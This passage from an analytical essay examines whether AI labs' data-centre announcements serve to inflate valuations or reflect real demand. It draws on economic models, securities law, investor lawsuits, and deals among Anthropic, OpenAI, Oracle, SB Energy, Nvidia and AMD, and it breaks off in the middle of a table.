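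c = (1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + wa/r)

dollars next year. Here r is the return investors require, w is the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price, and a is how much weight investors put on the latest profit when they forecast later ones. If managers never expect to sell, w is zero and c is 1 + r, so they sacrifice nothing worthwhile. With r at 10% and a at 0.2, managers who expect to sell a tenth of their shares will give up $1.47 next year for a dollar now. At three-tenths they will give up $2.51.

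The need to issue new shares raises w in the same way as managers' own plans to sell, which makes Stein's model relevant to a lab that raises money every few months. But the model applies only in part. Its managers cut investment that outsiders can't see, and Stein notes that investors can easily identify spending on something like a new factory. Stein also expects less pressure on the profits of start-ups, since their current earnings reveal little about their future. Even so, companies can be trapped into inflating a signal that no longer fools anyone.

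The critics' arguments rely on conflicting assumptions about investors. Griffith's account depends on investors taking press releases at face value, in which case a bragawatt can lift a valuation for almost nothing. The overbuilding in the worked example occurs only if investors are alert, in which case only commitments that would hurt a weak company can lift a valuation, meaning contracts with real penalties or money already spent.

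Two episodes suggest that investors do not always value AI companies by the size of their infrastructure announcements. OpenAI had said it was committed to $1.4 trillion of data centres, but by the time of the article in The Star it had lowered the target to $600 billion. Unless the two figures cover different years, it withdrew more than half of the commitment, and investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion that November. In December 2025, Oracle raised its planned capex for the 2026 fiscal year by $15 billion, to $50 billion, without raising its revenue forecast to match. Its shares fell, according to *Oracle Corporation*, a page by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that acts for investors. Oracle also missed revenue estimates that day, so the spending plan was only part of the bad news, but investors did not take it as proof that sales would grow.

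### Is announcing cheap compared with the gain?

A company can abandon a public target or a letter of intent with almost no penalty, and several of the largest letters did not lead to the deals they described. US law makes it risky for companies to lie about such plans but gives them a lot of room to be optimistic.

The broadest rule is Rule 10b-5, made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about anything important to investors, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It therefore covers private labs as well as listed companies, and press releases as well as financial statements. It does not oblige a company to volunteer bad news, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the rule's ban on misleading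 statements. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless, and that the deception caused their loss.

A letter of intent passes this test easily. Nvidia and OpenAI said they had signed one for at least 10 GW, which was true. A company that claimed to have a binding contract when it had only a letter would be in far more trouble.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts and plans extra protection. Investors cannot win damages over a forecast if the company identified it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour protects only companies that already file reports with the SEC, excludes initial public offerings, and does not restrict the SEC's own cases. OpenAI does not have it because it is a private company. Anthropic did not have it for its prospectus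 but now has it for most later forecasts. Courts also tend to excuse forecasts that come with specific warnings even when the statute does not apply, which makes the difference smaller.

Listed companies must also notify the SEC, usually within four business days, when they sign an important agreement outside their ordinary business. The rule covers only binding agreements, which excludes most letters of intent, and private companies don't file these notices. A cloud company can often treat a sale of computing as ordinary business unless the company depends heavily on that customer. This may be why Anthropic's $6.8 billion contract with CoreWeave is missing from CoreWeave's filings.

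The law is stricter about documents used to sell securities to the public. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that, under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers generally need to show only that the documents contained an important misstatement or omission, and don't have to prove intent. The investor suit that has got furthest relies on that Act.

Oracle sold $18 billion of notes in September 2025, about two weeks after signing a five-year, $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. Seven weeks after the sale, it borrowed another $38 billion for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve the contract. The noteholders complain that Oracle said in the offering documents only that it "may" borrow more, when it was already planning to. According to Insurance Journal (2026), they say their notes fell in value and began trading like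 the debt of lower-rated companies. They also allege that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of Oracle's $455 billion backlog, which Oracle had attributed only to "certain significant cloud contracts".

On 2 December 2026 a New York judge, Andrew Borrok, refused to dismiss the case. According to one reading of the decision, reported by Ehsan, Borrok wrote that Oracle could not tell a half-truth about where its backlog came from. He did not rule on whether the claims are true. Oracle's backlog has since reached $664 billion, and the company still hasn't disclosed OpenAI's share.

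The other suits are at earlier stages. A Michigan pension fund sued in a Tennessee state court in July 2026 over $25 billion of notes that Oracle sold in February. The fund alleges that OpenAI missed its own revenue and user targets, and that Oracle knew and left this out of the offering documents. Oracle's shareholders sued in federal court in Delaware, claiming that executives overstated how quickly AI spending would turn into revenue. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments over dismissal on 18 December.

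The shareholders have a harder case because they are suing under the 1934 Act and must prove intent or recklessness. In The D&O Diary's *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure Related Securities Suit* (2026), a specialist in such litigation thought the original complaint was premature and read more like an accusation of bad management than of misrepresentation. The shareholders have since replaced it with a 105-page version.

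The suit against CoreWeave comes closest to one about bragawatts. An investor alleged in January 2026 that the company had promised more data centre capacity than it could deliver, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026). CoreWeave's shares rose almost 350% after its March 2025 listing and fell sharply late that year. In between, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Class Action Lawsuit* by BFA Law, a firm that represents investors, a planned merger with a data centre company failed and CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because an outside developer was late.

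Oracle's investors, by contrast, say that the company advertised real contracts but kept quiet about the debt and the dependence on one customer that came with them. The law seems to constrain companies more when they hide the cost of a firm commitment than when they announce a vague one. Any legal costs also come late, because investors usually sue after the share price has fallen. The company and its insurers normally pay any settlement.

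Firm commitments are expensive well before any court enforces them. Oracle's interest bill rose 55% to $1.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and by early December its shares had lost 44% of their value since January. The rating agency S&P downgraded its debt in July to one step above junk, according to 高. The premise that announcements are cheap therefore fails for deals like Oracle's. It holds for targets and letters of intent, but an alert investor should ignore those.

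### Do the people who announce benefit from the price?

The company is often the biggest beneficiary of a high valuation. The presentation reported by the Financial Times put OpenAI's total cash shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. If OpenAI covered all of it by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would own about 18% of the company. At half that valuation, they would own about 31%. Managers who want to protect existing shareholders therefore have a good reason to want a high price, even if they never sell their own shares.

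Personal gain matters too, though it is harder to see. Existing holders supplied only about 3% of the shares in the sale Anthropic first proposed, so few insiders were cashing out through the listing. But a high share price still makes staff with shares richer on paper, and it lets the company pay them with fewer shares. Partners also benefit. Nvidia's shareholders gain if investors expect large chip orders, so its signature on a letter with OpenAI is not an independent check on OpenAI's demand.

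However, investors who keep their shares for years pay for any site that turns out to be a mistake. A lab that raises money every few months is under more pressure to look good, but its investors can also punish exaggeration more easily because they remember its last promises.

*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a manager who cares about the company's share price and divides effort between raising sales and raising profit margins. Investors learn most about the manager's ability from whichever of the two the manager is working on, so if they believe the company is pursuing growth, they pay more attention to its sales. That rewards the manager for pursuing growth, which confirms the investors' belief.

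This effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that random shocks to sales vary as much as managers' ability does, and that a fifth of any shock carries over into the next year. If investors think the company is pursuing growth, and effort on sales and effort on margins are equally productive, a surprise dollar of sales raises investors' forecast of next year's profit by 60 cents, while a surprise dollar of margin raises it by only 20 cents. If the manager gives the share price half as much weight as current profit, growth remains the better choice as long as effort on sales earns more than about 84% of what it would earn on margins.

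The company therefore pursues growth for too long, and then changes course too sharply. Aghion and Stein's example is Amazon, which concentrated on growth until about the end of 1999 and then mainly cut costs for almost two years. Analysts changed what they looked at over the same period.

AI companies have shown some of this behaviour. Anthropic's third-quarter margin fell mainly because it bought expensive computing, and OpenAI's cut in planned spending from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion looks like the abrupt change of course. But unmet customer demand could also explain Anthropic's purchases, and a shortage of money could also explain OpenAI's cut. Studies of past share prices and investment are a better test of whether companies cater to investors than these two cases.

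Jensen made the darkest version of this argument in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, written after the technology crash of the early 2000s. Jensen calls a company overvalued if only luck would let it deliver the results that justify its share price. Its managers come to realise this, but they can hardly ask the board to help them bring the price down. So they do things that look like growth, such as buying other companies with their expensive shares and spending heavily on projects that investors expect to pay off. In the worst cases, they turn to fraud.

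Jensen guessed that Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and argued that its managers destroyed that $30 billion by defending the excess. Nortel, a telecoms equipment maker, spent more than $33 billion on 19 companies between 1997 and 2001 and later wrote most of them off. Jensen put the cost to Nortel's shareholders at $44.5 billion.

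Overvaluation does not always hurt shareholders. Jensen acknowledges the economists Shleifer and Vishny's argument that a company can use overpriced shares to buy real assets cheaply, leaving its original shareholders better off even if the share price later falls. A lab that sold overpriced shares and bought useful data centres with the money would benefit its earlier investors. Nortel's shareholders lost because the things it bought were worth so little.

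Jensen's theory also depends on whether managers themselves believe they can justify the price, which outsiders rarely know. The Tennessee complaint makes roughly this kind of allegation, claiming that OpenAI's finance chief privately doubted whether the company could pay for all the computing it had ordered. Nobody has tested that in court, and doubting whether a company can pay its bills is different from thinking its shares are overpriced. But Oracle's case in New York is now moving towards discovery, in which the two sides exchange internal documents, and the terms of its contract with OpenAI could become public.

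## The case that announcements follow demand and a contest for scarce inputs

The AI companies give a simpler explanation. They say customers want more computing than the labs can supply, new capacity takes more than a year to arrive, and a competitor will take whatever a lab doesn't sign for. If so, a lab would want most of the same data centres even if nobody traded its shares, and it would still have reasons to announce them.

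### What the labs report about demand

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It added that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past. That admission flatters the company, since it means that customer demand was higher than expected.

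Anthropic's revenue figures partly fit the claim that announcements follow demand. The company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure as more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar of computing infrastructure. That figure was already out of date when Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, because the third quarter had ended and computing had risen to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, which is only $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing.

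An average like this doesn't show what extra computing would earn, which is what matters to a company deciding whether to buy more. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its computing expense rose 77% between the second and third quarters, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Computing expense thus rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or $1.26 of extra revenue per extra dollar of computing. The same calculation for the previous quarter gives about $3. Some of the new computing went to research, which earns nothing at first, so $1.26 understates what customers paid per dollar of the computing they used.

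Analysts estimate that new computing capacity can bring in much more revenue than the chips cost to lease. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, is building a campus near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, that will draw 330 megawatts and give Anthropic 245 megawatts of usable computing from the second quarter of 2027. If the campus opened a month early, Anthropic could take in an extra $1.3 billion or more and would pay about $200 million to lease the chips, according to estimates that Parekh (2026) collected in an earlier post.

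The estimate assumes that Anthropic would sell all of this computing to customers and use none to train models, but Anthropic projected that training would cost it more than twice as much this year as serving customers. The estimate also uses a low chip price of about $10 million a year per usable megawatt. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent deals at about $16 million, which would raise the month's bill to $327 million and cut the gross margin from about 85% to 75%.

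The revenue side is plausible if new capacity sells as well as existing capacity. The analysts' $1.3 billion a month comes to $64 million a year per usable megawatt. If Anthropic ran 3 to 4 GW on average in the third quarter, which is a guess based on one newsletter's projection of 5 GW for 2026, it earned $17 million to $23 million a year per megawatt. Only about a third of the computing serves customers, so Anthropic earned about three times as much per megawatt on the computing it sells, or $51 million to $68 million, which is roughly in line with the analysts' figure. Critics of the buildout doubt that the next megawatt would sell at the same price.

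### Why labs order a year or more ahead

Anthropic procures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub. A developer has to construct the building, a utility has to connect the power, and chip suppliers have to fill the order. Vertiv now ships power and cooling equipment in prefabricated bundles that it says halve the usual installation time, but these don't shorten the wait for a grid connection.

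With that delay, computing that arrived in the third quarter of 2026 would have been ordered between the first and third quarters of 2025, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was between $376 million and $1.4 billion. By the time it arrived, quarterly revenue was $17 billion. To order the right amount, Anthropic's managers would have had to foresee twelvefold to forty-five-fold growth.

Anthropic ordered too little computing and filled the gap by renting at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a donation charge. Anthropic said the short-term computing cost "significantly more" than the same computing would have under multi-year contracts. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it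 about $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic.

This is some of the best evidence for the demand explanation, because Anthropic bought computing it could have done without and, as a result, reported a loss weeks before its listing. A company trying to make its accounts look good to new shareholders might have preferred the profit. But if it thought those shareholders cared more about growth than margins, it would have bought the computing anyway.

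The problem of how much capacity to order has a standard solution. Suppose a lab must decide now how much capacity to have in eighteen months, when demand is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 GW. Capacity costs $16 billion a year per gigawatt, which is 22V's figure scaled up. Each gigawatt that customers use brings in $32 billion a year, twice its cost. The table gives the year's profit in billions of dollars.

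| Capacity ordered | Demand is 2 GW | Demand is 4 GW | Demand is 6 GW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 GW | 0 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| 6 GW | −32 | 32 | 96 | 32 |

The lab does best on average by ordering 4 GW. Another gigawatt is worth ordering if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the revenue it would bring, at least equals its cost. If each dollar spent on capacity brings in two dollars of revenue when the capacity is needed, the lab should order any gigawatt it has at least a 50% chance of needing.

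At the Louisiana estimate of $6.50 per dollar, the lab should order any capacity it has at least a 15% chance of needing. That means ordering all 6 GW, although on average 2 GW will sit idle. At $1.26 per dollar, it should order only what it is 79% sure to need. The three ratios all come from estimates of the same company's business made within about six months, yet they justify anything from cautious to lavish ordering.

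A lab can therefore sensibly order far more computing capacity than it expects to use. Even if half the data centres announced in 2026 stood empty in 2028, that wouldn't prove the companies had announced them for show.

A reliable short-term market weakens the case for ordering early, because a lab that orders too little can buy the rest at a premium instead of losing sales. If short-term computing costs 50% more than computing ordered ahead, the lab should order ahead only what it is at least two-thirds sure to need. Anthropic hasn't published the premium. It also can't count on the supply, because SpaceX can leave its contracts at short notice and its filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes using the same data centres for its own AI models.

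Ordering in stages, as Anthropic does, strengthens the case. Suppose the building and power are a third of the yearly cost, and the lab can wait to see demand before it orders the chips. A site is then worth holding if the lab has at least a 25% chance of needing it, half the earlier threshold. So even an honest lab should sign up for more gigawatts of sites than it expects to fill with chips.

But the table covers only one year, and many of the contracts last for five to twenty years. If demand stays at 2 GW, a lab that ordered 6 GW under a five-year contract loses $160 billion. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, its customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own commitments ran to hundreds of billions. Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers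 who agree to multi-year minimums.

### Building before a rival does

A company may also build early to influence its competitors, which economists call capacity pre-emption. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence argued that an established company might deter rivals by holding spare capacity so that it could flood the market if they entered. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit questioned whether the company would carry out this threat, since flooding the market would hurt it too. Dixit concluded that capacity deters a rival only up to the amount the company would want to use after the rival entered.

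For example, suppose the price of a unit of computing is 120 minus the number of units on sale. Capacity costs 30 a unit and running it costs nothing. A company with no rivals does best with 45 units, which it sells at 75 each for a profit of 2,025. If a rival can enter by spending 450, it will add 22.5 units, which will lower the price to 52.5 and halve the first company's profit. The rival will earn about 506, more than its entry cost.

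If the first company builds 48 units instead, the rival can earn at most 441 and stays out. The first company earns 2,016, giving up 9 in profit to protect about 1,000. The threat is credible because the company has already paid for the 48 units and would earn most by running all of them if the rival entered. Building 60 units would deter the rival no more than building 50, because the rival can work out in advance that the company would leave ten of them idle after entry.

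In Dixit's model, a company builds more capacity than it would without rivals, but the extra capacity has to be real. A letter of intent won't deter a rational competitor, for much the same reason that it won't impress an alert investor. Executives are therefore unlikely to intimidate rivals by announcing projects they won't build, unless those rivals are as easily fooled as Griffith thinks investors are.

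The model also fits AI rather badly. The threat in the model depends on capacity that lasts and that the owner can't easily put to another use. AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, and a company with too many can rent them to a competitor, as SpaceX does. No one is likely to scare Google or Amazon out of the market either.

A contest for scarce inputs needs none of these assumptions. If one lab has taken a site with a grid connection, another lab can't have it, whether or not anybody feels threatened. Forlini quotes Anthropic describing the market for computing as "intensely competitive" and warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing, might put their own needs first.

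Anthropic has responded by signing with more than a dozen suppliers. Many are current or former bitcoin miners that hold power rights at old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects, rights that the big cloud companies missed or passed over.

Price plays little part in deciding who gets the power. According to Parekh, the energy analyst Hans Royal calculated that a commercial AI data centre could have paid $5,631 per megawatt-hour for electricity in the third quarter and still earned a return. The typical wholesale price is about $50. Royal's figure will fall if customers pay less for AI, but it would have to fall a long way before the cost of electricity discouraged anyone. Speed matters much more, which explains why labs take sites they may not need for years.

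### Why a lab would announce a purchase

A lab could sign all these contracts without announcing them, but several groups besides shareholders control things it needs, and many of those groups respond to publicity.

Local politicians decide on permits and tax breaks, and they like to be seen bringing in investment. Most of the guests at Hut 8's opening ceremony in Louisiana in October 2026 had something the project needed. They included the state's governor, Anthropic's head of compute, and about 300 bankers, investors and utility officials.

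Anthropic has also publicly promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. The promise can win over voters and regulators only if they hear about it.

Chip suppliers have reason to favour buyers whose buildings will be ready on time, and business customers may hesitate to depend on a lab that could run out of computing capacity. A developer can also borrow from a bank against a lease that a tenant has signed.

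These reasons explain announcements about particular sites much better than they explain national totals. A utility needs to know how many megawatts it must deliver to one substation and when, and a bank looks at the lease, so neither learns much from a headline of $500 billion. National governments are the main exception, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House. Otherwise, the audience for a very large total is mostly investors, suppliers and the press.

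A company competing for land and power also has a reason to keep quiet at first. If it announces a plan before buying the site, the owner may raise the price and rivals will know where to look. A lab in that position should negotiate in private and announce the project after signing.

### Checking the demand claims from outside

Most claims about unmet demand come from companies that are selling shares. Nvidia's revenue is a better measure of spending because it comes from chips that customers have bought. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for about 93% of that revenue. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $28 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, the quarter's data-centre revenue would equip nearly 4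 GW.

Companies across the industry are therefore building on a vast scale, whatever happens to individual announced projects. But Nvidia's buyers are mostly cloud companies and neoclouds, some of which Nvidia supports financially, and they could all be buying for the same mistaken reason. The overbuilding in Bebchuk and Stole's model would also produce strong chip sales.

Spending on AI by ordinary businesses is more relevant to the question, and it had nearly stopped growing by autumn 2026. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks payments by more than 70,000 American companies. Its economist Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending on tokens, the fragments of text labs use to meter usage, grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October. Spending had also been almost flat in August and September, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*.

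Businesses were still using far more AI. Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 21% in the month, so spending growth of 0.5% to 2.1% means they used roughly 27% to 29% more tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) had already reported a 41% price drop between March and September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cautions that no single index captures the whole market. Part of the drop also reflects customers switching to cheaper models.

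Ramp's data leave out consumers and foreign companies, and its customers may not be typical, but Anthropic's own numbers support the same conclusion. Its run-rate revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue annualises to $68 billion, so revenue in August and September can't have been far above July's pace. Most of the 47% growth between the two quarters must have come before August, so the slow quarter looks worse than that figure suggests.

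Falling prices are hard to reconcile with a shortage, because a seller with more customers than capacity can usually charge more. Anthropic cut prices and gave discounts in the same quarter that it rented $5.0 billion of expensive computing. But a lab may cut prices because a rival has a cheaper model, even if its own computers are full. It may also be short of computing only at busy times. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that business token use falls sharply at weekends, as ordinary card spending does, so a lab with enough computing for busy weekdays has plenty to spare at weekends.

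Research also uses computing, even though it serves no customers. Training costs more than twice as much as serving customers, so a lab can truthfully say it is short of computing even when it has enough to fill every paying order. According to the prospectus, customer demand exceeds supply, but outsiders cannot measure how much of the shortage comes from customers.

Demand for tokens may also be rising fast but be barely profitable to meet. If customers use 28% more tokens but spend only 1% more in total, the lab needs more computing to earn almost the same revenue, unless its chips and models become more efficient at the same pace. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, suggested that demand on the scale Silicon Valley assumes might exist only when computing is nearly free, according to 许. In that case, announcements would follow demand, as the labs say, but shareholders could still lose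 money on the announced projects.

The demand also comes from a narrow group. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that many of them are venture-backed technology and finance firms. 许 traces one loop in which the investment firm Coatue, an Anthropic shareholder, also invested in the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which spent heavily on Anthropic's models. Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy provided another 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) reports that the Financial Times linked this revenue to rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

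### Where the two explanations make different predictions

Both explanations predict large announcements in a boom. They differ on four things that outsiders can partly observe.

| | If companies announce to support valuations | If companies announce because of demand and competition |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Announcements bunch together shortly before a company sells shares | Announcements follow the availability of sites, power and chips, or come soon after a company has raised money to pay for them |
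| Contracts | Big totals with cheap exits if investors are easily impressed, or the most expensive commitments a company can bear if they are not | Firm contracts for whatever is scarcest and flexible ones for whatever can wait |
| Private deals | Few, since a deal that investors never hear about can't raise the price | Many, especially while a company is still looking for land and power |
| Investors turn against spending | Companies announce less and drop plans that they could still afford | Companies with cash carry on as long as their customers keep buying |

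Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations between the end of June 2026 and its first public filing in late October, just before it sold shares to the public. Critics would expect this timing, but Anthropic had also raised $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, so it signed the contracts soon after it got the means to pay for them. A lab that raises money every few months signs any contract shortly after one round and shortly before another, so timing is a weak test unless the dates are precise.

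Contracts provide a sharper test. A company trying to impress alert investors should commit to chips, the most expensive part of a data centre, while one competing for scarce inputs should commit to the site and power first and leave the chips until later. Anthropic says it defers chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain", which fits the contest explanation, but it has also signed about $161 billion of five-year leases on Google's chips. About a quarter of its total commitments are conditional or can be terminated, but many of the conditions concern whether a supplier can raise money or get permits, and these may not let Anthropic withdraw if its customers leave.

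The evidence on private deals mostly favours demand and competition. Anthropic's prospectus, which it published because the law requires one before a public sale of shares, was the first document to name its computing suppliers and give an amount for each. In October IREN, another former bitcoin miner, had an unannounced multi-year deal with Anthropic. A company that signed contracts mainly for publicity would hardly have kept so many of them quiet. Private investors may have known more than the public, though, since a lab can show them contracts in confidence and the contents often leak. Nobody can count the secret deals, because outsiders learn only of those that are later disclosed or leaked.

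Investors turned against data centre builders in October 2026. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, tried to list at a valuation of $30 billion with annual revenue of $59 million and only 46 of its planned 912 megawatts delivered. It withdrew after investors refused to buy even at a lower price, according to Weber and colleagues. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% that week, but its business needs borrowing costs closer to 6%.

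Companies that nobody will lend to have to cut back whatever their reasons for building, so only the behaviour of a company with plenty of cash can show which explanation is right. Anthropic had the cash, and its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its filings of October 26 and November 2. Investors were punishing the companies that build data centres at the time, but they had not yet asked Anthropic itself to spend less.

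## How a promise to buy computing raises money and creates a need for growth

Anthropic could keep signing contracts in October 2026 because it already had the cash. Many of the companies that build for the labs do not. A developer will struggle to borrow billions of dollars for a data centre without a tenant, and a twenty-year lease makes it easier to borrow. A lab's promise to pay can therefore help other companies raise money years before anyone uses the building. It also leaves the lab with bills it can cover only if its business grows much larger.

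### From a lease to a loan

The largest example is a campus planned for Pike County, Ohio. Its developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SB Energy started as a renewable energy company in 2019 and turned to data centres only in 2025 (Latitude Media, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 GW of computing equipment there (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, 2026). The leases run for twenty years (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, 2026).

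Two weeks after announcing the leases, SB Energy filed to sell shares to the public. It reported a contracted backlog of $439 billion, of which $430 billion came from data centres. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $138.7 million, and it had no data centres in operation. Its contracts covered nearly 9 GW, so the backlog comes to about $48 billion per gigawatt, or $2.4 billion per gigawatt each year if every lease runs for twenty years.

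SB Energy can use rent like this to borrow. In May 2026 it did so on a small scale, selling its first high-yield notes (bonds from a riskier borrower) to pay for a 50-megawatt data centre in Austin. A tenant had already leased the whole building, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale.

Lenders charge a developer less interest when they trust the tenant to pay the rent, so the developer can borrow more against the same lease. Suppose a tenant pays $100 million a year for twenty years and the developer uses all of it to repay a loan. At an interest rate of 6%, the rent can repay a loan of $1.15 billion. At 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, it can repay only $626 million.

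OpenAI doesn't yet have a strong enough credit rating, so Nvidia agreed to back its leases. Nvidia (2026) set out the terms in its accounts for the quarter that ended in July. It will cover up to $105 billion of rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults on the leases for the first 4.25 GW. That is about $25 billion per gigawatt, or roughly half the rent. The cover starts when each lease does and grows as SB Energy finishes each of nine construction phases. Nvidia expects the first phase to be finished in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. The cover shrinks over the life of the leases and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia's AI equipment. Nvidia can also choose to back the other 3.8 GW or so.

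Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion before reducing the figure to less than $120 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). If the first figure was for all 8 GW, most of the reduction came from backing only half the site, and the rest from covering about a fifth less per gigawatt. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Patrizio that the risk to Nvidia's balance sheet had made investors very nervous.

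Each of the three companies can present the same leases to its own investors.

| Company | What it agreed to | What it can show investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twenty years of rent on 8 GW | Capacity for future growth |
| SB Energy | To build and run the campus | Most of a $430 billion backlog |
| Nvidia | Up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults, and an investment in SB Energy | A site reserved almost entirely for its chips |

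It is less clear that the leases raised any company's valuation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's support for its customers had held down its share price. SB Energy had still not gone ahead with its listing by late October, according to Parekh.

The guarantee also leaves lenders with a large risk because it doesn't cover any phase that SB Energy never finishes. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia therefore covers only leases that have begun. The campus needs a 9.2 GW gas plant, which another SoftBank company is supposed to develop. When SB Energy filed, nobody had financed the plant or started building it.

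### Customers who receive shares

OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. In January 2026, OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy and joined SoftBank in investing a combined $1 billion in the company, which agreed to become an OpenAI customer, according to OpenAI (2026). SB Energy has since committed to buying at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028.

SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price, as part of the January deal for a site in Milam County, Texas. The warrants' estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion in June, and SB Energy will treat them as a discount on OpenAI's rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). OpenAI will receive just over 40% of the warrants when SB Energy lists its shares, and others only if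 SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels.

OpenAI therefore gains if investors value SB Energy highly, and its own leases are the main reason they might. It signed the Ohio leases just before SB Energy asked the public for money, timing that worries critics. Axios (2026) described the company as "awash in a sea of circular financing". But the Ohio rent is about $380 billion, and the warrants are worth less than 2% of that, so OpenAI is unlikely to have taken on the rent to make its warrants more valuable. The warrants may still have affected when the companies announced the deal and how heavily they publicized it.

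AMD used warrants to win a customer. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of its chips over several years and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The first batch of warrants vests when OpenAI installs the first gigawatt, and the rest vest as its purchases grow to 6 GW. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price reaching a series of targets, the last of them $600.

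Just before the announcement AMD traded at about $165, so 160 million shares were worth $26 billion. At $600 they would be worth $96 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, all the computing equipment in 6 GW of data centres would cost about $168 billion, so OpenAI could recover more than half of that by selling the shares at $600. This discount is largest when investors are most enthusiastic about AMD, and the buyers of the shares would provide the cash. AMD's existing shareholders would also bear some of the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company. They may still gain overall, as the shares rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement.

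American accounting rules limit how much a deal like this can inflate sales. AMD has to subtract the value of the warrants from the revenue it reports, but only their value on the day it granted them. If the share price later triples, OpenAI's discount triples, but AMD's reported revenue does not fall to match.

Labs also receive investment in stages, as in Amazon's milestone deal with Anthropic and Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent with OpenAI. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had committed to another $25 billion of share purchases, subject to conditions. Staging protects an investor from paying for a project that stalls. It also lets the companies announce a large total while paying only a small part up front, so it is equally useful to an honest investor and one seeking publicity.

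### What Nvidia has promised

Parekh, citing the technology news site The Information, puts Nvidia's support for data centre projects at up to $164.5 billion by the summer of 2026. This is the sum of four kinds of promise in Nvidia's accounts.

| Promise | Maximum | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio leases | $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults after a lease has begun |
| Agreements with AI clouds | $36 billion | If the clouds can't sell the capacity to others |
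| Data centre leases that Nvidia signed to pass on | $20 billion | Until another company takes over each lease |
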